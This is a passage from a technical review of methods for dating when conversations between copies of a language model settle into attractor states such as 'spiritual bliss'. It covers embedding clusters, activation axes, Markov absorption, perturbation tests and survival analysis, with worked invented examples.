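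The radius rule gives an arrival turn of 7 with a radius of 0.1, 6 with a radius of 0.2, and 5 with a radius of 0.5. Change-point detection with a penalty of $\beta = 0.3$ makes one cut, at the start of turn 6. With $\beta = 0.1$ it makes a second cut at turn 4, but the last segment still begins at turn 6. Only a penalty below about 0.02 adds a cut at turn 7. Somebody still has to choose the penalty, but in this example the arrival turn depends less on the penalty than on the radius.

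A cut alone doesn't show that the conversation reached an attractor state, because two copies that switch topics from octopuses to films also produce a clean cut. A sensible approach is to find the last cut, then check whether the segment after it lies in the region identified from the calibration runs.

*Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection under m-Dependence for Text Segmentation* (2025) extends the method to sequences of sentences, paragraphs or dialogue turns. The kernel version compares points with a similarity function, so it can detect changes other than a shift in the average. *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings* (2026) also proves that the estimated change points approach the true ones as the sequence grows, and reports strong results against other text segmentation methods.

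The proof assumes that messages more than $m$ steps apart are independent. In a self-dialogue, every message depends on the whole transcript before it, so the guarantee does not apply. The 2025 paper's synthetic test used $m = 20$, which is a third of a 60-message run. A researcher can still use the method, but should first check it on transcripts with a known break, such as the joined runs used to test a window judge.

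### How the radius moves the date

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) identifies when a transition occurs, although in a loop with only one model. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about music 50 times, instructed each time to make it slightly more natural and keep its meaning. A program then searched the sequence for clusters, which are stretches where the texts stay close together. Successive texts had to have a similarity of at least 0.8, and every text had to lie within a set radius of the cluster's centre. The program used cosine similarity rescaled to match human judgements. It allowed two violations in a row before closing a cluster, and a 95% radius needs this kind of tolerance.

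With the middle radius, the program found two clusters, and Tacheny places the transition between them at around iteration 20. The texts bear this out. Until then they mostly speak of bridging cultures and eras, and afterwards they increasingly speak of shared emotion. But the date depends on the radius:

| Radius | Clusters found | Last cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | iterations 30–47 |
| 0.2 | 2 | iterations 21–50 |
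| 0.3 | 1 | iterations 0–50 |

If the arrival turn is the start of the last cluster, it is 30, 21 or 0, depending on the radius. At the widest radius, the last cluster starts with the sentence Tacheny wrote, before the model has produced any text. At the narrowest, the last cluster ends at iteration 47, before the run does. Tacheny argues that the result is robust because every radius shows lasting clusters and no divergence. That is a fair argument that the loop settles, but it doesn't establish when.

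Tacheny also used only one starting sentence and one run per instruction, and defined attractors loosely. The centre of any cluster counts, so a conversation that stays on one subject for a few turns has an attractor.

In a second loop, the model had to summarise each text and then negate it. The program found no clusters at any radius, and Tacheny classed the loop as exploratory, with no stable structure. But in the printed texts from iteration 20 to iteration 50, every even-numbered text denies that there is a fixed reality or order, and every odd-numbered text asserts one. The program missed this alternation because it compares neighbouring texts, as a lag of 1 does. In a self-dialogue, plotting a separate path for each speaker would reveal such an alternation.

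### How the embedding changes the picture

Replacing the embedding model changes every distance, so a radius that works for one model is meaningless for another. This is a good reason to set the radius as a percentage of calibration messages. Ko and Geiping repeated their analysis with a second embedding model, which represents each message as 768 numbers, and the broad arrangement of the models stayed the same. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano still moved closer together when paired, by 70% instead of 68%. But the endpoints of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were now 13% farther apart than in self-dialogue, up from 1%. These results concern only where conversations end. Nobody has reported how far an arrival turn moves when the embedding model changes, and two embedding models could agree on the end region but place the messages leading to it differently.

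Reducing the number of dimensions can have a larger effect. For plotting, the team reduced the 384 numbers to their first two principal components. Between turn 1 and the last turn, the spread of Gemini Flash's messages across topics fell by 40% in the full space but grew almost sixfold in the two-dimensional plot. The plot also makes the models look more distinct than they are. In two dimensions, the variation between models is at least five times the variation within each model, but in the full space it is smaller than the variation within the model for five of the eight models. A researcher who uses such a plot to decide when a conversation reached an attractor may be relying on movement that the other 382 dimensions contradict. The same caution applies to Lopez-Sola and colleagues' two-dimensional map.

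### Asking the model where it is

In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell looked for regions by questioning DeepSeek-V3. He gave it the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection of people's chats with language models. At the end of each one, he asked it to "deeply feel into" whichever part of it was most alive at that moment. He embedded the answers and grouped them, and four methods of choosing the number of groups all gave five.

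The groups partly reflect what the conversations were about. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one of the groups was "sensual / embodied". Another group seems to have consisted of answers in languages other than English. A simple classifier could predict the group from the conversation alone with a kappa of 0.505, well above chance. A commenter objected that the groups were largely due to the question the model was asked, and suggested asking it something quite different, such as to describe its current processing, to see whether the same groups appeared.

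Bricknell asked the question only once per conversation, so the result can't show when a transition happened. To find out, an experimenter could copy the transcript after every turn of a self-dialogue and ask the question in the copy, which would leave the original run undisturbed. The arrival turn would be the first one from which the answers stay in one group. A question about raw feeling is a poor choice for detecting spiritual bliss, though, because it invites the language the experimenter is trying to detect.

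### A direction inside the model

Embeddings describe the finished text. The other option is to measure the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. (Kyle Fish, who set up Anthropic's self-dialogues, is one of the co-authors.)

They instructed each model to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They then had it answer as itself. If $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation for the ordinary answers and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ the average over the characters that the model fully adopted, the axis is the difference between them, and the position of a message is the projection of its average activation $h_t$ onto that axis:

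$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}, \qquad a_t = \frac{h_t \cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

A high value on this axis means that the model is close to its usual assistant character. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations far toward the low end, Llama and Gemma often began writing mystical, poetic prose. The axis is therefore a plausible but imprecise way to detect spiritual bliss. Angel and demon characters lie about equally far from the assistant, so a low value shows that the model has left its usual character but not which one it has adopted.

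The team also tracked the position through conversations of up to 15 turns between each model and a second model that played a human user. It stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, and fell during therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The published curves average up to 100 conversations per subject, so they don't show when the position changed in any one conversation. If it dropped suddenly in each conversation but at different turns, the average would decline smoothly and look like gradual drift. The paper doesn't report the turn at which any conversation crossed a threshold.

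Lu and colleagues do set a threshold, but for a different purpose. To keep a model in character, they prevented its position from falling below the 25th percentile of a large collection of separate answers, some in character as the assistant and some in other roles. Setting the threshold from separate material avoids the circularity of an end region, but this value would be far too lenient as a criterion for arrival. The average ordinary answer lies at about the same point, so roughly half of ordinary answers would already count as having left character. A cut-off near the lowest values that ordinary answers reach would work better.

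Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous one. The position seems to depend mainly on the message the model has just received. In a self-dialogue, that message comes from the other copy, so two copies could keep each other at a low value, away from the assistant end, for as long as neither wrote anything ordinary. A single practical question might bring both back, which a perturbation test could check.

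Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate such a position for Claude, because the method requires access to the model's activations. For the three open models, a researcher would need to do little more than run self-dialogues and record $a_t$ for each message. For each run, the researcher could then compare the turn at which $a_t$ falls permanently with the turn at which a judge first sees spiritual language.

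## Absorbing states and tests of whether a conversation can leave

A conversation that has stayed in an end region for ten turns may still leave it on the eleventh. The strictest criterion excludes this by definition. It says that a conversation arrives when it enters a set of states $A$ that it never leaves again:

$$T = \min\{\,t : X_s \in A \text{ for every } s \ge t\,\},$$

where $X_s$ is the state at turn $s$. No experiment can confirm such an arrival directly, because every run stops at some point. But the criterion comes with a theory that predicts the arrival turn from the probabilities of single steps.

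Whether a conversation leaves $A$ depends on how $A$ is defined. A conversation that passes from mania into near-silence leaves a set that contains only ecstatic language, but it may never leave a set that also contains near-silence.

### Expected turns until absorption

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. The chain is absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and every other state can lead to one, perhaps after several steps. Here is an invented example with three themes:

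| Theme of this turn | Next turn: ordinary talk | Next turn: gratitude | Next turn: bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary talk | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gratitude | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Bliss | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let $t_O$ and $t_G$ be the expected number of further turns until bliss, starting from ordinary talk and from gratitude. One turn always passes, and the rest of the wait depends on where the conversation has moved:

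$$t_O = 1 + 0.8\,t_O + 0.2\,t_G, \qquad t_G = 1 + 0.1\,t_O + 0.7\,t_G.$$

The equation for $t_O$ simplifies to $t_O = t_G + 5$. Substituting this into the other equation gives $t_G = 7.5$, so $t_O = 12.5$.

The same reasoning works for any number of states. Let $Q$ contain the probabilities of moving among the states that are not absorbing, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. Then $t = \mathbf{1} + Qt$, so

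$$t = (I-Q)^{-1}\mathbf{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.2 \\ -0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7.5 & 5 \\ 2.5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}12.5\\7.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inverse matrix also gives the average number of turns the conversation is in each state before it reaches bliss. A run that starts in ordinary talk at turn 1 has on average 7.5 turns of ordinary talk and 5 of gratitude, so bliss begins at turn 13.5 on average.

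Individual runs vary a good deal around this average. The probability that a run has not reached bliss after $n$ further turns is

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,(0.9)^n - \tfrac{1}{3}\,(0.6)^n.$$

More than half of the runs arrive within 10 further turns, but about 6% have not arrived by the end of a 30-turn run.

A chain can also have several absorbing states. When Anthropic let instances end the conversation, the ending was absorbing in the full sense, because the program stopped. Suppose that in the example a gratitude turn now leads to an ending with probability 0.2 and to more gratitude with probability 0.5. It still leads to bliss with probability 0.2, as before, but a run now has only 2.5 gratitude turns on average, so only half of the runs reach bliss. An option to leave can therefore halve the share of runs that reach bliss without making the step from gratitude to bliss any less likely.

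### Where the model fails

The calculation is valid only if the next turn's label depends only on the current turn's label. In a self-dialogue, it also depends on the earlier transcript. A "thank you" that follows a burst of mantras is probably more likely to lead to bliss than one that follows 20 turns about octopuses, even though both "thank you" turns have the same label.

A researcher can test whether the labels form a Markov chain by counting transitions. If bliss follows 40 of 200 gratitude turns, the estimated probability of moving from gratitude to bliss is 0.2. The researcher then splits the 200 turns by whether the run had already visited bliss and compares the share followed by bliss in each group. If the shares differ by more than chance would explain, the labels do not form a Markov chain. One remedy is to treat "gratitude before any bliss" and "gratitude after bliss" as separate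 states, although each estimate then uses fewer turns.

Random sampling also usually leaves some chance that the next message will break the pattern, so most end states are not strictly absorbing. (Some sampling settings discard the least likely tokens, which can reduce this chance to zero.)

The growing transcript can make up for this. Suppose that the chance of leaving bliss is 5% on the first turn and halves on every turn after that, because each new mantra makes another more likely. The probability of never leaving is then

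$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{0.05}{2^k}\right) \approx 0.90.$$

Nine in ten conversations would never leave the state, although each could leave at any turn. The chance of leaving can also rise over time, as it may have in the Claude Opus 4.5 run where one instance eventually remarked on the silence.

### A state with a small leak

Suppose instead that a conversation leaves bliss with a constant probability of 0.05 per turn. If it enters bliss at turn 17 of a 30-turn run, the probability that it is still there 13 turns later, without ever having left, is

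$$0.95^{13} \approx 0.51.$$

About half of such runs would show no exit, so an experimenter cannot tell from one of them whether the state is absorbing or metastable. Over a longer period the difference is large. An average stay in bliss would last 20 turns, and if each exit led back to ordinary talk, the next visit would begin about 12.5 turns later. The conversation would then spend about 62% of its turns in bliss but have no arrival turn under the strict criterion.

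To rule out an exit rate of 5% with 95% confidence, a researcher needs 59 turns in bliss without an exit, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. These turns can come from several runs if the exit rate is the same in all of them. In the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, all five standard runs of DeepSeek reached bliss. If each spent its last 15 turns there, the 75 turns without an exit rule out rates above about 4%. A state with a 4% exit rate lasts 25 turns on average, so these conversations could still have left bliss soon after the experiment ended. The 14-message windows could also have missed an exit that lasted only a turn or two.

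### Disturbing a loop on purpose

Waiting for a rare exit takes many turns, so an experimenter may prefer to provoke one. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) inserted text into loops, usually 30 steps long, that fed GPT-4o mini's output back to it. He wanted to know how much text it takes to move a settled loop and whether the loop stays moved.

A loop's response may depend on the program as well as the model, so Kaplanski compared three rules for building the next input. Let $X_t$ be the text that the model receives at step $t$, $Y_t$ its output and $r_t$ the name of the speaker:

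$$\begin{aligned}
\text{append:}\quad & X_{t+1} = \text{clip}(X_t + Y_t)\\
\text{replace:}\quad & X_{t+1} = \text{clip}(Y_t)\\
\text{dialogue:}\quad & X_{t+1} = \text{clip}(X_t + r_t + Y_t)
\end{aligned}$$

"Clip" means the program keeps only the last 12,000 characters, or about 3,000 tokens. In the append loop, the model continued a text. In the two replace loops, it either paraphrased the text or summarised and then negated it. In the main dialogue loop, it wrote both sides of a conversation between a curious user and a helpful agent.

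The inserted text was 5 to 400 tokens long and usually went in at step 15. It was a neutral paragraph on another topic, a string of random English words, or an output from late in a different run of the same loop. Kaplanski calls this last kind "adversarial", although it contains no hostile instructions. It fits the loop but may lead it to a different outcome.

To measure the effect, he embedded the last 4,000 characters at every step and sorted the results into 12 clusters. Each disturbed run had an undisturbed partner with the same starting text, called a control. A pair of controls showed how often two runs end differently by chance. He then distinguished three outcomes, which have simpler names here:

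- **Switch:** the disturbed run ends in a different cluster from its control.
- **Escape:** the run jumps to another cluster when the text goes in, and ends outside its original cluster.
- **Capture:** the run jumps, and ends in the same cluster that it jumped to.

### How many runs left, and how many returned

In the append loop, 41.5% of runs switched after 20 tokens of adversarial text, 51% after 50 tokens, and 67% after 400 tokens. Kaplanski estimates that the rate passes 50% at about 40 tokens, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242. But two undisturbed runs ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time, so the inserted text added at most 32 percentage points. In a smaller pilot, 24% of runs switched after neutral text and 18% after random words, which is no more than chance would produce.

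Most switches were not escapes. Of the 200 runs that received 400 tokens, 69 jumped. Of these, 32 stayed in the new cluster, 24 moved on to a third and 13 returned to the original one. That makes 28% escapes and 16% captures. (The paper gives about 36% for escapes, but only 34.5% of the runs jumped at all.)

Only 13 runs, fewer than one in five, returned to their cluster after a modest disturbance. If each cluster were an attractor, most should have returned. The clusters may be too small. Another method, which looks for dense regions, found only two in the undisturbed runs of this loop, so a run that jumps between two of the 12 clusters may never have left the larger region around them.

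Kaplanski then let the append loop keep its full history, as a self-dialogue does, and raised the dose:

| Inserted tokens | Jumped | Escaped | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

He concludes that whether a disturbance lasts depends on memory. With the 12,000-character limit, the inserted text drops out of the model's input after 10 to 15 steps, and the loop drifts back.

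The figures for 400 tokens, the largest dose he used with both kinds of memory, don't support this very well. Among the runs that jumped, 81% escaped with the short memory and 78% with the full one. The larger difference was in how many runs jumped, 34.5% with the short memory and 68% with the full one. Those jumps came before the transcript was long enough for the program to cut anything, so memory can't explain the difference. The cluster boundaries may have differed between the two experiments.

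The high escape rates at large doses also need careful interpretation. An insertion of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters long, which more than fills the 4,000 characters that determine the cluster, so a change of cluster is almost guaranteed. Undisturbed runs may also change cluster between step 14 and the end, and Kaplanski does not subtract this background rate. Some of the 79% would probably have ended in a different cluster without any insertion.

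Running the loop for 50 more steps raised the capture rate for 2,000 tokens from 31% to 46%, close to the 53% for 1,500 tokens, so most of the dip in the table came from stopping at step 30. But when the clusters were recalculated to include the extra steps, the final rate was only about 15% for every dose. The capture rate for the same conversations therefore depends heavily on which steps are used to calculate the clusters.

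The content of the inserted text matters as well as its length. At doses of 1,500 tokens or more, repeating a single passage to the required length produced escapes in 54% to 58% of runs, while joining several different passages produced escapes in 74% to 79%. Kaplanski suggests that the loop recovers more easily from repeated content.

### Text that stays in the transcript

In the replace loops, the inserted text replaced everything the model would receive at the next step, so each run was in effect starting again from a new text. Between 94% and 100% of runs switched, even after random words, but this doesn't necessarily mean the loops were easy to disturb.

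To separate the two effects, Kaplanski showed the model the inserted text for one step, then removed it and kept the model's reply. The switch rate in the replace loops fell to between 12% and 32%. In the append loop, it fell from 54% to 40% with 80 tokens and from 70% to 36% with 200. A disturbance left in the transcript keeps affecting the model, so tests of whether a conversation recovers by itself should also try removing the disturbance.

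### The dialogue loops

The dialogue loops are the closest to a self-dialogue, although their two speakers had different roles. They tended to end in a type of conversation, such as coaching, reassurance or feedback on creative work, more than on a particular subject. In the main loop, 76% of runs switched after a neutral paragraph, 54% after random words and 60% after adversarial text.

Kaplanski takes these rates as a sign that dialogue is easy to redirect, but it is more likely that two dialogues with the same start often end differently anyway. Longer insertions had no more effect than short ones: neutral text of 5 tokens led to a switch in 62% of runs, 20 tokens in 70%, and 400 tokens in 58%. The pilot's 0% switch rate for undisturbed dialogues doesn't rule this out, because the pilot also lists 0% for the append loop, where separate controls disagreed 35% of the time. If undisturbed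 dialogues end differently nearly 60% of the time, the inserted text had almost no effect.

Inserting 80 tokens of neutral text led to a switch in 72% of dialogues at step 5, 78% at step 15 and 52% at step 25. This suggests that a dialogue becomes harder to redirect as it goes on, which would mean that its exit probability is not constant. Part of the drop may occur because an insertion at step 25 leaves only four steps for the run to diverge from its control. In the append loop, however, late insertions worked as well as early ones (62% and 60%).

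In a smaller dialogue loop, the two roles were an explorer and an expert, and each question asked for more detail than the last. Adversarial text switched 64% of the 25 runs, with an interval from 44% to 80%. All of these figures are switch rates, so they show where the dialogues ended but not whether any left a pattern and returned to it.

### Four criteria for an attractor-like loop

Kaplanski also proposes a checklist that does not depend on a disturbance. A loop is "attractor-like" if it meets at least three of the checklist's four criteria, and a strong attractor if it meets all four.

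1. **The end region is predictable.** A classifier must predict the final cluster from an earlier position with at least 70% accuracy.
2. **The path recurs or lingers more than a null would.** The run must return to earlier positions, or stay in one cluster, clearly more than a comparison set does. The comparison can be the same run with its steps in random order.
3. **The result survives a change of embedding model.** The loop must fall in the same class of high, medium or low recurrence under at least two of three embedding models.
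4. **The loop re-enters, contracts or collapses.** The path must return to a region after leaving it, alternate between two states, stop spreading out across repeated runs, or collapse into very little variety.

The append loop and both replace loops met at least three of the criteria. The main dialogue loop did too at first, but failed a stricter test of predictability. In that test, the classifier had to predict the end region at step 10 for families of starting prompts that it had not seen during training:

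| Loop | Accuracy, familiar prompt families | Accuracy, new prompt families |
|---|---|---|
| Continue (append) | 80% | 73% |
| Paraphrase (replace) | 90% | 60% |
| Summarise and negate (replace) | 91% | 63% |
| User and agent (dialogue) | 60% | 34% |

For every loop except the append loop, much of the apparent predictability came from recognising the type of prompt. A self-dialogue study may use a dozen versions of one invitation, and a classifier could likewise predict the ending very well because the conversations began alike.

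Other parts of the checklist are lenient. Almost any conversation that changes slowly will linger more than a version with its turns shuffled, especially if the windows overlap. The fourth criterion counts a loop as contracting even if its spread grows by up to 1.5% per step, or about 35% over 20 steps.

The checklist also doesn't require a loop to return to its pattern after small disturbances, although Kaplanski's own glossary defines an attractor by that return. A loop can meet all four criteria without anyone having disturbed it. The checklist would be a useful first screen for self-dialogues, but it can't replace disturbing them and checking whether they return to the pattern.

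### An escape test for a self-dialogue

This kind of test is easier to run on a language model than on most other systems, because the experimenter can copy the conversation at any point and continue each copy differently.

1. Run self-dialogues with varied openings until each has met a stated criterion, for example five turns of bliss in a row.
2. Copy each transcript into several branches. In some, insert nothing. In others, replace the next message with a neutral question, such as how to remove a coffee stain, or with a short task, such as planning a three-day trip. In a further set, insert a message of the same length in the style of the conversation, to check whether any interruption at all has an effect.
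3. In half of the disturbed branches, leave the inserted message in both histories. In the other half, remove it after the first reply.
4. Continue every branch for a fixed number of turns, and have a judge label them without knowing what went in.
5. Record the share of branches that leave the pattern, the share that return, and the number of turns that the return takes.

The first reply is weak evidence that a conversation can leave bliss, because chat models answer questions, and Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depends mainly on the message it has just received. Nearly every branch may therefore leave bliss for at least one message. The better test is whether the copies go on discussing coffee stains or drift back to mantras.

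The speed of the return also helps show why a conversation returns to bliss. In the invented chain, a conversation that the question has moved to ordinary talk takes 12.5 more turns on average to reach bliss, the same as a new conversation. If disturbed branches return after three turns while new conversations that open with the same question take 12, the earlier transcript must be causing the faster return. If both take about 12, the model has a general tendency towards bliss, and the earlier transcript does not speed the return.

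If the follow-up is too short, an experimenter would mistake slow returns for permanent escapes. With the chain's probabilities, a third of the branches would still be away from bliss after 13 turns, and it takes 32 turns for that share to fall below 5%. The number of conversations also matters, because even if 20 out of 20 independent conversations return, the true return rate could be as low as 86%. Twenty branches of one transcript would be even weaker evidence, since they share the same history.

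The results would also help estimate when conversations reached the attractor. If they return reliably after a disturbance at turn 20 but not after one at turn 12, they became stable somewhere in between. If the theme had already settled by turn 12, an arrival turn based on labels alone would be too early.

### Whether "attractor" needs such a test

The argument for calling a state an attractor without an escape test is that conversations converge on it, as in the very similar paths that Fish described to Asterisk. In a system without memory, convergence would be enough if the starting points were varied, because a disturbance only moves such a system to another starting point. If it reaches the same end from every starting point, it must also return there after a disturbance. Anthropic's audits, which involve many different tasks, come closer to having varied starting points than its self-dialogues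 do.

A self-dialogue has memory, so whether conversations converge on a state and whether they return to it after leaving are separate questions. Similar beginnings can also produce similar endings without anything pulling the conversations toward them. The term explains less when it is defined loosely. A note in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* defines an attractor state as "a set of patterns that consistently play out in complex systems", which would include the greeting at the start of a conversation.

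"Attractor" seems a fair name for an ending that conversations reach from clearly different starts, as long as it means only that. Claims about an attractor's strength need more evidence. Anthropic called spiritual bliss a "remarkably strong" attractor, and in *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* Zhang describes the patterns he saw as "hard to break out of". Conversations that stay in a pattern while nobody interrupts them are weak evidence for either claim, because an interruption might have ended the pattern. None of DeepSeek's arithmetic runs reached bliss, for example, and if one practical message at the start can prevent bliss, a similar message at turn 20 might also end it.

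## From per-turn labels to one arrival turn

A repetition threshold, a judge or a region in embedding space can each give every turn a yes/no label, where yes means that the turn fits the attractor state. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, an invented run of 20 turns might look like this:

$$0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1\;\;1$$

The pattern appears in turn 3, in turns 7 to 10, and from turn 13 to the end of the run. A researcher has to reduce these per-turn labels to one arrival turn, then summarise arrival across many runs, including those that never arrived.

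### Four turns to choose from

Let $y_t$ be the label of turn $t$, $H$ the horizon, and $k$ the number of yes labels in a row that the persistence rule requires. The researcher could record any of these turns:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{first entry:}\quad & T_{\text{first}} = \min\{t : y_t = 1\}\\
\text{start of the first sustained stay:}\quad & T_{\text{start}} = \min\{t : y_t = \dots = y_{t+k-1} = 1\}\\
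\text{confirmation of that stay:}\quad & T_{\text{conf}} = T_{\text{start}} + k - 1\\
\text{last entry before the horizon:}\quad & T_{\text{last}} = \min\{t : y_s = 1 \text{ for every } s \text{ from } t \text{ to } H\}
\end{aligned}$$

With $k = 3$, they are turns 3, 7, 9 and 13 in the example.

First entry makes sense when a single occurrence matters. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) counts a dialogue as failed at the first turn whose safety score drops below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, because one unsafe answer can do harm even if the next one is fine. First entry is a poor definition of reaching an attractor state, because a conversation should tend to stay in that state.

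Sleep researchers have the same problem, since people often doze off and wake again. *LPS and its relationship with subjective–objective discrepancies of sleep onset latency* (Kawai, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2023) reports sleep recordings from 149 psychiatric patients. The median time from lights-out to the first half-minute of sleep was 10.5 minutes, but the median time to persistent sleep was 22.5 minutes.

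The start of a sustained stay is the natural choice for describing when a conversation settled. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* uses the same convention, defining sleep onset as the start of two consecutive half-minutes of a particular sleep stage. If a program has to decide during the run whether to stop, the right choice is the turn at which the stay is confirmed.

Last entry comes closest to the strict absorbing criterion, but it only requires the conversation to stay in the state until the horizon, not forever. The result therefore depends on the horizon. If the example had stopped at turn 10, its last entry would be turn 7. If it had stopped at turn 12, it would have no last entry, and if it had stopped at turn 13, its last entry would be turn 13, based on a single turn.

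Cancer researchers use a similar measure for patients' quality of life. *Comparison of three longitudinal analysis models for the health-related quality of life* (Anota, Barbieri and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the time to a first deterioration from the time to a "definitive" one, with no later recovery. A deterioration also counts as definitive if the patient drops out after it, so some count only because there are no later measurements. To avoid the same problem, a researcher who uses last entry should also require a minimum length for the final stay.

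A conversation that has stayed in an attractor state for a sustained period may still leave it. Healy, Engler and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of Definitions of Sustained Disease Progression in Relapsing-Remitting Multiple Sclerosis*, followed 929 patients and counted disability as progressed if it was worse at two consecutive visits, usually six months apart. Under four definitions based on a standard disability scale, between 15.8% and 42.2% of patients progressed, but about half of them or fewer stayed at the worse level until the end of follow-up. Patients with longer follow-up were more likely to improve again. Stopping at 30 turns could likewise miss later exits from an attractor state.

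### Separate rules for entering and leaving

Many labels come from a score and a cut-off. If the score hovers around the cut-off, the labels flicker even though the conversation hardly changes. Suppose that a judge scores seven turns for spiritual language as follows:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
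| Label with one cut-off, 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Label with 0.70 to enter and 0.50 to leave | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a single cut-off and $k = 3$, the run has not arrived by turn 7. With separate thresholds it arrives at turn 2. If $a$ is the threshold for entering, $b$ the lower threshold for leaving and $s_t$ the score, the label is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \ge a\\ 0 & \text{if } s_t < b\\ y_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

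A thermostat works similarly, to keep the heating from switching on and off every few seconds. Lopez-Sola and colleagues' confirmation rule for symbolic compression also sets a lower threshold for the supporting windows than for the final label.

Ignoring short interruptions also makes leaving harder. *Sleep Instability Correlates with Attentional Impairment in Boys* treats a period of REM sleep as continuous despite interruptions of up to 15 minutes. If a self-dialogue can likewise leave the pattern for up to two turns without ending its stay, the last entry in the 20-turn example moves from turn 13 to turn 7. The allowance should be short, because three turns would merge the isolated yes at turn 3 with everything after it.

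The sleep study also has different persistence rules for different kinds of evidence. The lightest stage of sleep must last ten minutes to count as sleep onset, but half a minute of any deeper stage is enough. A researcher studying spiritual bliss could similarly accept one turn of mantras but require several turns of profuse thanks.

### How long a stay must last

A longer persistence rule prevents more false alarms but misses or delays more real arrivals. The size of both effects depends on how often the labels are wrong. Suppose a judge mislabels each turn with 10% probability, independently of its other mistakes. The false-alarm column below applies to 15 turns of ordinary talk. The last column applies to a conversation that enters the attractor state at turn 16 and stays there until the horizon at turn 30.

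| Yes labels in a row required ($k$) | Chance of a false alarm | Average delay in the recorded start, if the run could go on | Chance of missing the arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0.1 turns | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.7 turns | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1.9 turns | 3% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 8.7 turns | 48% |

Requiring three consecutive attractor labels instead of one removes nearly all of the false alarms with little downside. Requiring ten leaves almost half of the real arrivals unrecorded, because a single wrong label restarts the count.

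These numbers understate false alarms because a real judge's mistakes tend to cluster. If it mistakes one warm farewell for spiritual language, it will probably do the same with the next. Overlapping windows make this worse. A longer rule also helps less when the conversation really enters the state but then leaves it. When Healy and colleagues required three consecutive visits instead of two, their results hardly changed, and they concluded that the reversals probably reflected real fluctuations in the disease.

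There is no standard value of $k$, and medicine has no standard for how long a change must last before it counts. According to *Measuring Treatment Response in Progressive Multiple Sclerosis*, trials have required a worsening to last anywhere from 12 weeks to 6 months. To choose how long sleep must last to count as sleep onset, Kawai and colleagues tried every length from half a minute to an hour and compared the results with patients' own estimates of how long they had taken to fall asleep. Twelve minutes fitted best overall, but 19.5 minutes fitted best for patients who had insomnia symptoms and moderate or severe sleep apnoea, whose sleep is more broken.

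A researcher could choose $k$ for self-dialogues the same way, by having people mark the arrival turn in a sample of transcripts and finding the value that gives arrival turns closest to theirs. The best value may differ between models, as it did between groups of patients. But using a different $k$ for each model would make their arrival turns harder to compare, so a single value that works tolerably for all of them is usually better.

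### Runs that have not arrived

Once each run has an arrival turn or none, the researcher needs a summary of the whole set. Consider ten invented runs with a horizon of 30 turns:

- Six runs arrive, at turns 12, 15, 17, 18, 20 and 22.
- In one run, the models end the conversation at turn 7, before arriving.
- Three runs have not arrived by turn 30.

The simplest summary is the mean of the six arrival turns, 104/6 = 17.3. This underestimates how long runs take because it leaves out the three runs that took longest. The mean also depends on the horizon. If the experimenter had stopped at turn 18, it would be 15.5. If the experimenter had continued to turn 60 and the three remaining runs had arrived at turns 35, 44 and 58, it would be 26.8.

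The three unfinished runs are censored, or right-censored in the full statistical term. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study closes. The standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I*. Let $n_i$ be the number of runs still under observation and not yet arrived just before turn $t_i$, and $d_i$ the number that arrive at that turn. The estimated share that has not arrived by turn $t$ is

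$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Each factor is the share of waiting runs that get past one arrival turn without arriving. If the run that ended at turn 7 counts as censored for now, nine runs are still waiting at turn 12:

| Turn | Runs still waiting | Arrivals | Share not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 0.67 |
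| 18 | 6 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.44 |
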